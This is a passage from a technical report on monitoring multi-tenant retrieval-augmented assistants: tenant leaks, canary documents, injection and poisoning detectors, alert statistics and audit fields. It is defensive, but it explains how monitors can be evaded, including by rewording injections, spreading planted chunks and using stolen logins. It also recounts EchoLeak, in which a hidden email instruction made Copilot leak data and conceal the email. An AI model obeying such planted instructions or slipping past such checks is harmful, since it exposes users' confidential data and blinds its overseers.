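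The remedy is an independent ownership register, which lists the folders, mailboxes and upload accounts that belong to each customer. The operator compiles it from contracts or the source systems' administration records, and the monitor uses a chunk's source address to look up its owner. The register needs only one line per source, so a few thousand lines may cover millions of chunks. It must not come from the ingestion pipeline, or any wrong customer number the pipeline assigns to a chunk will be in the register too. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions* applies the same principle to access control, with two independent layers so that one still works if somebody misconfigures the other.

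Bad labels are also a serious problem in the research. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems in *Protection Is Not One Event* and concluded that claims of zero leakage almost always depend on fragile assumptions, such as error-free permission metadata. They cite one study in which defences for graph-based retrieval remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted.

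Finally, an assistant can skip retrieval by using a semantic cache, which saves answers and reuses them for later questions with a similar meaning. If an employee of shop_0377 asks about supplier discounts and the cache then serves the same answer to the clerk at shop_0412, no search runs and the log has no chunk to check. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) proposes limiting reuse to the same user or session, which means fewer cache hits and more calls to the model. Limiting it to the same tenant would preserve more cache hits, but colleagues with different permissions could still see each other's answers. Either way, the operator should log each cache hit with the chunks behind the original answer, and run the ownership check on those chunks for the new reader.

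Saved conversations can also leak between tenants. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) found a flaw in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, that let one logged-in client restore another tenant's saved conversation. The attack worked in all 200 trials and involved no document search.

A tenant-level check also misses leaks between departments of one company. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found such a leak in MemClaw, a commercial service that stores shared memory for groups of AI agents. An agent with a low trust level could fetch another group's memory by its ID. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for this lookup checked only whether the tenant matched. The operator fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts failed. In its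 guide to multitenant RAG, Microsoft says isolation should extend to individuals within a tenant, so an operator with such rules has to compare users and access groups as well as companies.

### Canary documents

A canary document is a harmless marked page that the operator plants in one tenant's store to detect retrieval by the wrong user. For shop_0377, it might be a short note about storing spare laptop chargers, with a random code at the end. The operator uploads it through the same connector as the shop's real documents and keeps a separate list of each tenant's code. If the code appears in a prompt for shop_0412, that proves a fault, whatever the tenant and owner fields contain. A connector with the wrong customer number would mislabel the note along with the contracts, but the operator's list would still link the code to shop_0377. The canary would not reveal a mistake that affects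 only one contract.

Security teams have long used decoys of this kind to catch intruders. *PHANTOM* (2026), a system for generating them, relies on nobody having a legitimate reason to touch one, so any access justifies an alert. But an AI assistant's search will fetch the charger note for shop_0377's own staff whenever they ask something similar, so only retrieval from outside the shop counts as a fault. The note also has to be true, since the assistant may repeat it to an employee.

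The code should be long and random enough that it can't occur by accident. Ibrahim and colleagues generated a new identifier with 122 random bits for every test, confirmed that it was not already present where they planned to look, and recorded which request it belonged to.

Waiting for a leak to hit a canary by chance can take a long time. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which is about decoy passwords and keys, gives the probability of detection as

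$$\Pr(\text{detect}) = \frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta),$$

where an intruder picks one item at random from $m$ real ones and $k$ decoys, and $\beta$ is the chance that the detector misses a decoy. With 5 canaries among 1,995 real pages and a perfect detector, the probability is 0.25%. Search doesn't pick at random, so the operator can do much better by asking for the canary. A test account at shop_0412 asks every hour where to keep spare laptop chargers, which shop_0377's note answers better than any other page. The operator knows who is really behind the test account, so this also exposes mistakes in sessions and tenant values if they affect that account. The probes should cover every route to the data, including follow-up questions, cached answers, tool calls and fetching by ID, and they should run again after each software update.

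The assistant's answers are also worth searching for canary codes, because this can catch a cached reply that left no entry in the retrieval log. The model may drop the code when it paraphrases the note, so an answer without a code doesn't prove that nothing leaked. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a similar check for users who try to copy out a company's store. Its method inserts marker strings into the retrieved chunks and treats any marker in the output as a violation.

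### How much 300 clean probes prove

If each probe has a probability $p$ of revealing a leak, independently of the others, the chance that 300 probes find nothing is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 \approx \frac{3}{300}.$$

By the rule of three, which is the approximation $3/n$, the 300 clean probes in Arceo and Narsing's gated system are compatible with a leak rate of up to about 1%, and the 90 clean injections with up to about 3.3%. At 100,000 requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 leaks a day. Ordinary questions would probably leak less often than probes aimed at other tenants' documents, but the probes alone can't establish that.

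A test with 300 probes would often miss a fault as rare as the one Budigi and Sirigiri simulated. At a leak rate of 0.2%, the chance that none of the probes shows a leak is $0.998^{300}$, or about 55%. The operator would need about 1,500 probes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak.

Adding more probes won't reveal a leak that none of them tests for. In one of Margalit and colleagues' experiments, none of 80 searches by agents outside a group returned the group's memories. In another experiment on the same service, 72 of 164 searches returned a memory that the agent wasn't entitled to see. The first experiment gave an upper bound of 4.6% on the leak rate, by the interval the researchers used, but that bound did not apply to the second.

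An ownership check over the whole log doesn't have this sampling problem, because it examines every chunk recorded as reaching a prompt. Its errors come from wrong labels and missing entries, which canary probes can reveal. Running both is therefore more useful to an operator than running ten times as many probes.

### Blocked candidates

Whether a blocked chunk from another tenant deserves attention depends on where the filter runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three designs, and a blocked candidate has a different meaning in each:

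| Design | A blocked candidate from another tenant |
|---|---|
| Search everything, then filter | Normal, since all tenants' chunks compete in the ranking |
| Filter during the search, with a second filter behind it | A fault: the first filter let the chunk through and the second caught it |
| A separate index for each tenant | A fault: the query went to the wrong index, or the document did |

In the first design, the filter can block a very large number of candidates. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect on search quality by fetching five times as many chunks as they needed and then filtering. The search found all the relevant permitted chunks when the store held 100 chunks, but only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000, because nearly all the fetched chunks belonged to other tenants. An alert for every blocked candidate would be useless in such a system, and a better first step is to move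 the filter into the search.

Blocked candidates can still reveal probing, in which a user words questions to land near another tenant's documents. A clerk at another shop who asks forty times in a day what shop_0377 pays its suppliers is probing, even if the filter stops every attempt. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security for tools that connect AI models to outside data, notes that unusual access patterns can sometimes reveal data leakage. Because ordinary questions about laptop returns will always bring up other shops' policies too, reviewers can compare each user's blocked candidates with those of colleagues who do similar work, then read the queries of anyone far above the rest. This review can happen during the day, but a chunk from another tenant that reached a prompt calls for an immediate response.

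### Shared documents

Legitimate sharing is likely to be the main source of false alarms. A franchise may use one returns policy for thirty shops, a manufacturer may supply the same manual to all its dealers, and an accountant may use one account for two companies. A rule that requires a document's owner to match the tenant retrieving it will report all of these as leaks, and staff may stop reading the alerts after a week.

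The table `may_read` prevents these false alarms if it lists every sharing agreement with its start and end dates. Many agreements cover only one folder or document, so the operator may need an extra column for the document. If a false alarm still occurs, the right fix is to add the missing agreement for that document and tenant. Marking the document as safe for everyone would stop the alert, but it would also hide a real leak of the same document to a third company.

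The logged access rule helps sort the alerts. If a chunk reached the clerk under a rule called "franchise-shared", someone can confirm the agreement with the two shops in a few minutes. If the rule was "tenant-match" but the chunk belongs to a different tenant, sharing can't explain the access, so either the rule compared the wrong values or a label changed after the search.

### When every retrieval is authorised

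The ownership check cannot detect harm that comes from combining results that each person was allowed to read. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analyses a case where several accounts within one tenant work together to discover whether a particular document is in the store. The victims are other users of the same tenant.

Burnat considers services that add random noise to the relevance scores before choosing the top-k, so that one account can learn little about any single document. A number called ε measures how much an account can learn, with lower values meaning better privacy. If several accounts send the same question and average what they get back, the random errors partly cancel. Burnat proves that for $k$ accounts the combined leakage grows with the square root of $k$:

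$$\varepsilon_{\text{joint}} \approx \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_{\text{account}}.$$

If a service limits each account to a privacy loss of ε = 1, ten accounts that combine their results reach about 3.2 and fifty reach about 7.1, though none exceeds its own limit. When Burnat simulated the attack with ε = 4 and let the attackers see the noisy scores, their chance of correctly telling whether a store contained the document rose from 53% for one account to 64% for twenty, where 50% is guessing. Under realistic conditions, with a million passages and only the top five results visible, twenty accounts reached only 54%, even at the weakest privacy setting tested. Accounts at other tenants learn nothing this way unless access control has already failed.

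Burnat looks for such groups by clustering similar queries and counting the accounts that appear in each cluster within a period of time. In a simulation with 30 accounts, the detector found every group of 2, 5, 10 or 20 colluding accounts and raised false alarms in 4% of the trials without collusion. But the innocent accounts sent random queries. In a shop, the clerks would all ask about returns in the week after Christmas, so the false alarm rate would probably be much higher. Burnat acknowledges that colluders can also evade the detector by making their questions different enough. To use the detector, an operator needs to log the query text or its vector, not just a hash.

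As stronger evidence that the tenant boundary held, Burnat also proposes that the provider produce a cryptographic proof that all of a query's results came from the requesting tenant's index. An outside auditor could verify the proof without seeing any documents. Burnat estimates that one proof takes about nine seconds to produce for an index of 100,000 documents, which is too slow for every request, so the auditor would verify a random sample of about 1,400 queries. That sample would almost certainly catch a fault that affects 1% of queries, but it would probably miss a single leaked contract. The proof also can't detect a contract that the pipeline put in the wrong tenant's index before the audit began.

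## What does a rise in flagged chunks mean?

A flagged chunk is one that a detector, content policy or sensitivity label has marked as suspicious or restricted. Unlike ownership violations, flags appear every day even in a store that no attacker has touched. A rise may come from an attack, a software update or heavier use.

### Where flags come from

Most injection classifiers are small language models that read one piece of text and estimate how likely it is to contain instructions meant for an AI. They don't check whether the text is true. The planted returns policy contains a false number but no instruction, so its scan result in the log was "clear".

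These classifiers are sensitive to the format of the text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on the output of software tools that AI agents use. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without inserting any attack, so that the outputs would be harmless. At their default settings, the classifiers flagged between 0% and 93% of these outputs. One, PIGuard, gave its top score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

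PIGuard's results on real injections varied just as much. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless texts, it caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, one of the two agent benchmarks. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. Liu concludes that a classifier works on text that resembles its training data in form, and recommends that operators measure false alarms on their own material. Every classifier except PIGuard also missed most injections that contained instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task, and the best of them caught 39%.

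Content moderation models detect material such as threats, hate speech and sexual content, but they are weak at finding injections. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a general safety model from Meta, which detected 42% of the injections. In a support assistant, a moderation flag will often mean that a customer wrote an abusive ticket.

Sensitivity labels and data-loss policies concern who may see a document, not whether anyone has tampered with it. Each kind of flag needs its own count, because a combined "flagged" total of labels and detector hits will jump when the finance team labels its quarterly files.

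Poisoning detectors look for false statements. Because a chunk's text alone reveals little, they examine how the chunk relates to the question, to the other chunks or to the model's answer. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that has a small model answer the question from each chunk alone, then measures how densely the chunk repeats words from the question and that answer. Planted text tends to score high because it has to rank well and push one particular answer, although a well-written FAQ entry might score high for the same reasons. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which looks for words that recur across the retrieved documents and strongly influence the answer. These words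 can also reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

A poisoning detector may cover only one kind of attack. *RAGuard* (2026) targets fabricated facts and explicitly excludes six others, including hidden instructions, slanted opinions and floods of irrelevant passages that push useful ones out of the results.

### D-SCAN and TRIS

D-SCAN, from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, uses the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to each earlier word as it writes the next one. For each retrieved document, D-SCAN adds up the attention on its words and divides by the document's length. It then converts the results into shares $\hat{w}_k$ that sum to one, and computes their entropy:

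$$H_{\text{doc}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat{w}_k \log \hat{w}_k.$$

With five documents and equal attention, the entropy is ln 5 (about 1.61). If one document gets 80% of the attention and the other four get 5% each, it falls to 0.78. Ren and colleagues found that entropy was lower when the context included planted documents, a pattern they call attention collapse. A simple linear classifier combines entropy with related measures to detect whether an answer was under attack, and it can also identify the document that drew the attention.

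The researchers tested D-SCAN on three sets of questions, with five retrieved documents per question. In the poisoned half of the cases, they replaced two of the five with documents made by the PoisonedRAG method. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned case higher than a random clean one. It ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 when the model generated ten answers per question, and from 0.80 to 0.88 when it generated one. D-SCAN also worked when the planted documents failed to change the answer, so it could warn an operator before a user received a wrong one. Checks on the model's confidence would have misled the operator, because the model was more confident on average when the context was poisoned.

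It is unclear how well this would work for the shop's assistant. All three test sets used questions that require combining several documents, which naturally spreads attention out. The clerk's question about laptops needs only one chunk, so attention might concentrate on that chunk even when it is the genuine policy. D-SCAN also needs access to the model's internal values, which many commercial models don't provide, as Edemacu and colleagues note about similar detectors.

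Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter that sits between the search and the model and needs no such access. It has three layers:

1. A second embedding model turns the retrieved chunks into new vectors. The filter sorts these into three clusters and keeps only the largest.
2. The filter compares the question with the first twenty words or so of each remaining chunk, and discards any chunk that nearly repeats it. Simple attacks copy the question into the planted text to make it rank well.
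3. A language model answers the question from memory. It then checks each chunk against that answer, and the filter drops chunks that clearly contradict it.

The third layer is slow, so by default it runs only when the first two disagree. The default filter cut the attack's success rate on three datasets from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. The tests used 100 questions from each dataset, with five planted passages per question and 50 retrieved, and the model was GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023.

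An attacker can get past the second layer by rewording the copied question. In a test on Natural Questions with reworded passages, the attack succeeded 32% of the time with the first two layers and 15% with all three. Running the third layer on every query added 16 to 19 seconds. The third layer also depends on what the model learned in training. When Munir and colleagues asked about ten events more recent than the model's training data, the third layer made no judgement on any of them and kept every chunk. It would probably do the same for a shop's return period, which the model is unlikely to have learned.

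The chunks that the first layer discards would make poor alerts. In the test with reworded passages, it removed about 17 of the 50 chunks per question. By the reported averages, only two or three of those were planted, so more than four-fifths were harmless. The assistant can do without a few harmless chunks when it has 50, but a reviewer could not read fourteen false alarms for every question. Munir and colleagues did not measure false positives in production and say larger-scale tests are the most pressing follow-up.

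### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the support assistant handles 100,000 requests a day with ten chunks each, so the detector scans a million retrieved chunks, 20 of them malicious. The detector catches 95% of malicious chunks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

$$\text{true flags} = 20 \times 0.95 = 19, \qquad \text{false flags} = 999{,}980 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000.$$

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 19 out of 1,019, or about 1.9%. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need 34 hours to read one day's flags.

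Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this problem to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders and argues that the computer security field still doesn't understand how low a false alarm rate has to be. For half the flags in the example to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one harmless chunk in about 53,000.

Existing tests are too small to show that a detector is this accurate. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs in Liu's two agent benchmarks. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.16%, or about 1,600 false flags a day at a million chunks a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 53,000 would take about 159,000 harmless chunks with no flags. An operator with a million retrievals a day can collect that many from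 its own system, but someone has to confirm they are harmless.

Shire and Kim trained a detector that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data, but its precision fell from 89% when one input in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.15% if one input in 50,000 were an attack.

Even a detector with a high AUC can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUC of 0.936, about the same as D-SCAN's best result. When 2% of cases were attacks, only 24% of its alerts were real.

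Other evidence can make the flags much more useful. Suppose all the malicious chunks, but only 2% of the falsely flagged ones, came from accounts that had uploaded their first document that week. A reviewer who started with those accounts would check 19 real flags and about 20 false ones.

### Counting flags by source

If false flags occur independently, their daily number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With an average of 1,000 false flags a day, the standard deviation is about 32. An alarm on the total would miss an attack that adds 20 flags, because 20 is less than two-thirds of a standard deviation and more than a quarter of attack-free days have at least 1,020 flags.

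A count for each source makes it visible. Suppose the million retrieved chunks come from 5,000 folders, mailboxes and connectors, each averaging 0.2 false flags a day. If six of the malicious chunks are in one folder and the detector catches them all, that folder has at least six flags. The probability of this happening by chance is

$$\Pr(X \ge 6) = \sum_{x=6}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-0.2}\,0.2^{x}}{x!} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-8},$$

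which is less than one in ten million.

The operator runs this test on 5,000 sources every day, so unlikely counts will turn up somewhere. The next table gives the number of false alarms to expect across all the sources:

| Flags in a day that trigger an alarm | Chance for one source | False alarms across 5,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1.8% | About 88 a day |
| 3 or more | 0.11% | About 6 a day |
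| 4 or more | 0.0057% | One every 3 to 4 days |
| 5 or more | 0.00023% | One every 3 months |
| 6 or more | 0.0000075% | One every 7 years |

The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. If the operator accepts a 5% chance per day, each source's limit is 0.001%, and the lowest threshold that meets it is five flags.

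An attacker who spreads 20 chunks over 20 folders can avoid this alarm. Each folder then gets about one extra flag, and about 900 folders have at least one flag on an ordinary day. Grouping flags by uploader or ingestion date may put the attacker's flags back in one group, but each new grouping adds tests, so the threshold has to rise a little.

### Busy days, repeated flags and slow rises

A source's flag count has to be compared with the number of its chunks that the system scanned. The folder in the example averages 0.2 flags a day because the search fetches about 200 of its chunks a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. In the week after Christmas, questions about returns might raise that to 6,000 chunks a day, and the expected number of flags would then be six. The operator should multiply the source's usual flag rate by the number of its chunks scanned that day, and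 compare the flag count with the result. When calculating the flag rate, the operator should leave out chunks with the scan value "not scanned", because including them would make the rate look lower when the scanner falls behind.

The right denominator depends on what the operator wants to know. To find out whether someone has planted documents, the operator can divide the number of distinct flagged chunks by the number of distinct chunks scanned. To find out how often users were exposed, it can divide the number of requests with a flagged chunk in the prompt by the total number of requests. One planted chunk retrieved a thousand times adds one to the count of flagged chunks and up to a thousand to the count of affected requests.

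The probability of one in ten million is also correct only if the six flags are independent, and flags on retrieved chunks often are not. A detector normally gives the same text the same result every time. If it flags a harmless chunk and six clerks ask questions that fetch it, the folder gets six flags from a single mistake. Counts like these are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. A common model for them is the negative binomial distribution. Under that model, with the same average of 0.2 but a variance three times the average, the chance of six or more flags is about one in 250. About 20 of the 5,000 sources would then reach six flags every day.

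Counting distinct content hashes instead of retrievals removes most of the repetition. Some will remain because near-identical pages have different hashes, and a folder may contain fifty pages made from one template. The operator can check the threshold against its own past logs, for example by counting how often any source reached five distinct flagged chunks in the last 90 days. If that happened every week, the threshold is too low, even if it came from the formula.

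A patient attacker might add one malicious page a day and never reach five. A cumulative-sum test can find this kind of slow rise. It keeps a running score for each source,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5),$$

where $x_t$ is the number of flags on day $t$. The 0.5 lies between the normal average of 0.2 and the one flag a day that the operator wants to catch. On normal days the score drifts back to zero, but at one flag a day it grows by about 0.5 a day.

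With the alarm set at a score of 7, chance alone will trigger it about once every three months across the 5,000 sources, the same as the five-flag rule. A source that rises to an average of one flag a day will trigger it after about two weeks, compared with about nine months on average under the five-flag rule. The cumulative test is slower to catch a sudden burst of, for example, six flags, so it makes sense to run both tests. Overdispersion affects this test too, so its alarm level needs the same check against past data.

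### Innocent causes of a spike

Once the count is clearly above normal, someone has to find the reason. Several ordinary events leave a recognisable pattern in the log:

| Cause | Pattern in the log | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New detector version | Flags rise in unrelated sources as soon as the version changes | Run both versions on the same saved chunks |
| Bulk import | The flagged chunks share an ingestion date and a format | Confirm the import with whoever ran it, strip the formatting, scan again and read what is still flagged |
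| Documents about attacks | The flags come from a security team's folder | Read whether the text quotes an instruction for people or addresses one to the model |
| Busy day | Retrievals rise as much as flags, with few new flagged chunks | Compare rates and count different hashes |
| Security test | The flags match a tester's account and schedule | Compare the hashes with the tester's list of planted texts |

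An attack may occur on the same day as a detector update. If the old version also flags a chunk that nobody has reviewed, the update didn't cause that flag.

Imports cause false alarms partly because detectors react to formatting. In Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 25% of ordinary software documentation pages, but 6% after Liu removed markup such as HTML tables and badges. Another detector, Sheltron, takes a setting for the type of text it is reading. It flagged 4% of one benchmark's harmless outputs when the setting was "tool_result" and 86% when it was "other". A connector update that drops this setting could therefore look like a large attack. Confirming that an import was planned doesn't show that its contents are safe, though, because an attacker may have put a malicious page in the source folder beforehand.

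Security documents are harder to handle because detectors often flag harmless text about security. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on topics such as security and system instructions from public datasets, and their best detector flagged 31% of them. A simpler detector put the probability of an attack at 72% for a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Raising the threshold would help little, because most false alarms scored above 0.9. Extra training on 419 harmless examples nearly eliminated false flags on text written in the same style, but left the rate on the public prompts at 31%.

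Exempting individual chunks by content hash, after someone has read them, is better than exempting the security team's whole folder from scanning. An attacker could put a malicious page in an exempt folder, and it would not be scanned. With a content hash, the exemption ends if anybody edits the chunk.

### When the count stays flat

A flat count shows only that the detector is flagging about as much text as before. If the ninety-day returns policy is the only planted page and the operator runs only an injection classifier, the count will not change. It will also stay flat if the attacker planted documents before the operator started measuring, because the baseline already includes the flags on those documents.

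Attackers can also test their text in advance, since anyone can download most of the classifiers in Liu's study and reword an instruction until it passes. Liu used only fixed attacks from public benchmarks and therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

A low count of flagged chunks can mean that the detector has stopped working. TRIS keeps a chunk when the call to its checking model fails, so that the assistant can go on answering during an outage. A monitor that counts only discarded chunks would then show few or none. The operator can detect this by tracking the share of chunks with a completed scan. The operator can also put a harmless text in a test tenant, choosing one the detector is known to flag, and retrieve it every hour. If no flag appears, the detector or the logging has failed, but a flag doesn't show that the detector would catch anything new.

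### Reading Microsoft's detector fields

In Copilot's audit record, XPIADetected marks suspicious instructions in a file. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) explains that another field, JailbreakDetected, is true when the user's own prompt appears to contain an attack. An analyst looking for planted documents therefore needs XPIADetected, while a rise in JailbreakDetected is a reason to look at users.

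According to Nakibly, Copilot automatically blocks malicious prompts and ignores malicious instructions in files once it detects them. If that works, a rise in XPIADetected mostly reflects failed attempts. The rise is still worth investigating, because an attacker whose first file triggers the detector may upload a second one that doesn't.

Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigators also describes a true value in JailbreakDetected as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack, according to TechInformed. In the playbook, more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is likewise worth checking but not proof of an attack, because heavy users, automated workflows and tests can all produce that many. Given the base rates, the same caution makes sense for XPIADetected.

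In its post introducing the playbook, Microsoft (2026) recommends that investigators first establish who used the assistant, when, and through which service. They should then check which resources it accessed and whether that fits the person's normal work before weighing the detector's result. If a file in the shop's store were flagged, the analyst would find out who had asked the question and which folder the file was in before deciding whether the flag was a false alarm.

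Labelled content can matter more than either attack field. Suppose a company has a policy that Copilot must not use files labelled "highly confidential". If Microsoft's record shows a successful read of such a file, and no block appears in PolicyDetails because that field is empty, the control probably failed. Neither attack field would be true, since the file contains no malicious instruction. In one such fault, Copilot summarised confidential emails that a policy should have kept from it.

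The expected number of such reads is zero, so a single one deserves investigation, as with an ownership violation. The analyst first has to confirm that the policy covered that label, user and application on that date, because staff legitimately use Copilot on many labelled files. If the record shows that the policy check was deferred, the analyst also has to wait for its result.

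## Which sources and retrieval patterns point to a poisoned document?

The injection scan cleared the ninety-day returns page. To find a page like that, an operator has to check not just its wording but also where it came from and which questions retrieve it. The retrieval log records both, so this monitoring works with any model, unlike detectors that need the model's internal values. But many harmless documents also come from new sources or are retrieved unusually often.

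### What counts as a new source

User u_60077 added the ninety-day page to shop_0412's policies folder. Whether the page counts as new depends on which fields of its log entry the operator compares with the past:

| What has to be new | Does the ninety-day page trigger an alert? | Ordinary events that also trigger one |
|---|---|---|
| Full document address | Yes | Every new document |
| Folder | No, the policies folder is years old | New folders and connectors |
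| Uploader, for that tenant | Only if u_60077 has never added a document there | New staff |
| Folder and uploader together, for that tenant | Yes, if u_60077 normally works in other folders | New staff and changes of duties |

The last definition is usually the most useful. It has to include the tenant because an accountant who works for two shops may upload regularly at one and be new to the other.

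Log-monitoring software can apply such a definition directly. Elastic's *New terms rules* describes alerts for values that appear for the first time in a set period, such as the past 30 days. Each rule can include up to three fields, which is enough for the folder, uploader and tenant. If the period is too short, many ordinary values look new. A long period can miss a poisoned document. With a 90-day window, someone who uploads a harmless page in January can upload a false one in March without triggering the rule again.

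### How many new sources to expect

An operator needs to know how much novelty is normal before treating it as suspicious. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, gives a simple answer. If the log contains $N$ retrievals, and $N_1$ sources appear in it exactly once, then

$$\Pr(\text{next retrieval comes from a new source}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

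To see why, we can pick one retrieval from the log at random and treat it as the last. Its source would have been new only if no other retrieval in the log came from the same source, and $N_1$ of the $N$ retrievals meet that condition.

Suppose a fairly small assistant has 200,000 retrievals in its log, and 400 sources appear only once. The estimated share of retrievals from new sources is then 400/200,000, or 0.2%. At 50,000 retrievals a day, the operator should expect about 100 a day from new sources without any attack. On most days, chance alone would put the count between roughly 80 and 120. A planted page that five people fetch would raise it from 100 to 105, which is too small a change to notice against that variation.

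These figures count each source once per request, so a question that fetches eight chunks from a new manual adds one to the day's total rather than eight. The estimate assumes that tomorrow's questions and documents resemble those in the log, so a new connector or a product launch will raise the count.

A new source is therefore weak evidence of poisoning on its own. If an attacker plants one document a month, a reviewer who reads every retrieval from a new source would read about 3,000 for each planted document.

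### Combining novelty with other records

The operator can narrow the search with other fields. In an invented example, 60 of the day's 100 retrievals from new sources involve documents indexed within the past week. In 15 of those, the uploader had never before added anything for that tenant. In 3 of the 15, the new document replaced an older page as the top result. Three documents a day is few enough for someone to check each one with the shop.

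The last condition, which concerns the document's topic, requires comparing rankings over time. Until November 28, the shop's established policy ranked first for questions about returning laptops. From then on, the new page ranked first. An attacker who wants to replace a true answer generally has to cause a change like this, because the true answer is already in the document store. A genuine policy update causes the same change, but the person responsible for the old policy will know about it.

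A document's age can be measured from its creation date or its ingestion date. An uploader can often set the creation date, but the ingestion date is harder to fake because it comes from the operator's own software. Ingestion dates can make old files look new, though. When an operator attaches an old file server, the pipeline may index ten-year-old files in one night. The operator can explain a large import like this by checking which connector the files came through.

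Scoring documents by how many of these conditions they meet works better than requiring all of them. If an attacker steals the login of a manager who has uploaded policies for years, the uploader isn't new, so a rule that requires every condition will miss the poisoned document. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores will still reach it, though later in the day.

Most of the conditions are known at ingestion, three days before the clerk's question in the example. An alert at that point can prevent the wrong answer, but it also creates more work, because the shop will add many documents that no question ever fetches. One compromise is to score documents at ingestion, review only the highest-scoring ones immediately, and review the others when a search first puts them in a prompt.

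### The first time someone changes a knowledge base

An operator can also watch for unfamiliar accounts that change the store itself. Elastic's Bedrock tampering rule raises an alert the first time an identity successfully changes a knowledge base or one of its data sources. It covers eight kinds of action, including starting an ingestion job, adding or deleting documents directly, and altering a data source. The rule runs every five minutes, so an alert may arrive before any user has fetched the new text.

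Elastic gives the alert medium severity and lists planned maintenance and automated deployments as likely causes of false alarms. It advises analysts to look for a matching change request and check that any new storage location belongs to the organisation. If an outsider controls that location, they can keep changing the assistant's documents without changing the knowledge base itself again.

The rule alerts on new identities, but an attacker may not need one. If u_60077 saves a false page in the shop's shared folder, a service account copies it into the knowledge base during that night's scheduled ingestion. The service account has started the same job hundreds of times, so the rule doesn't alert. With default logging, the rule also misses documents that someone adds by direct command. It is most likely to catch a stolen login or an administrator doing something unusual. The operator still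 needs a check on folder and uploader to catch the false page.

### Mailboxes and web pages

A new source is a much stronger sign of poisoning in a closed collection than in an open one. If only three people write to a shop's policy folder, a page from a fourth is worth checking by phone. A support mailbox, however, is meant to receive messages from strangers. If 3,000 of the 20,000 retrievals from that mailbox come from senders who appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next retrieval comes from a new sender is 15%, so a new sender is almost no evidence of poisoning. For web search, the share may be higher.

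*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an outsider could exploit by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its ordinary search could fetch the email along with internal documents, and the instructions could make Copilot send confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the details became public in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

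Microsoft's injection classifier missed the researchers' email, so a count of flagged chunks would not have risen. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, which would have kept it out of a log that lists only cited sources. A full retrieval log would have shown the email as a message from an outside sender, like hundreds of harmless ones.

This case stands out because of the other text in the prompt with the email. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping text from outside senders apart from internal documents and restricting access according to where content came from. A monitor can use the same distinction by looking for prompts that contain both a message from an unknown outside sender and a chunk labelled confidential. Employees will sometimes have a legitimate reason to combine the two, such as asking for help answering a new supplier. The combination should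 still be much rarer than a message from a new sender, so a reviewer could look at each case.

For web pages, the operator can compare sites instead of page addresses, since a familiar news site publishes new pages every hour. A page that appears for many unrelated questions is also worth checking, whatever site it is on.

### Chunks that appear for too many questions

An attacker who wants to reach most users needs a hub, a chunk that ranks highly for many unrelated queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier image search experiment in which one planted item, designed using only 100 queries, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. Such a hub is conspicuous in retrieval logs because every search that returns it adds an entry.

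To look for hubs, the operator counts the queries in which each chunk reached the top-k during a period such as a week. The next step is to compare each count $x$ with the typical count:

$$z = \frac{x-\mathrm{median}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

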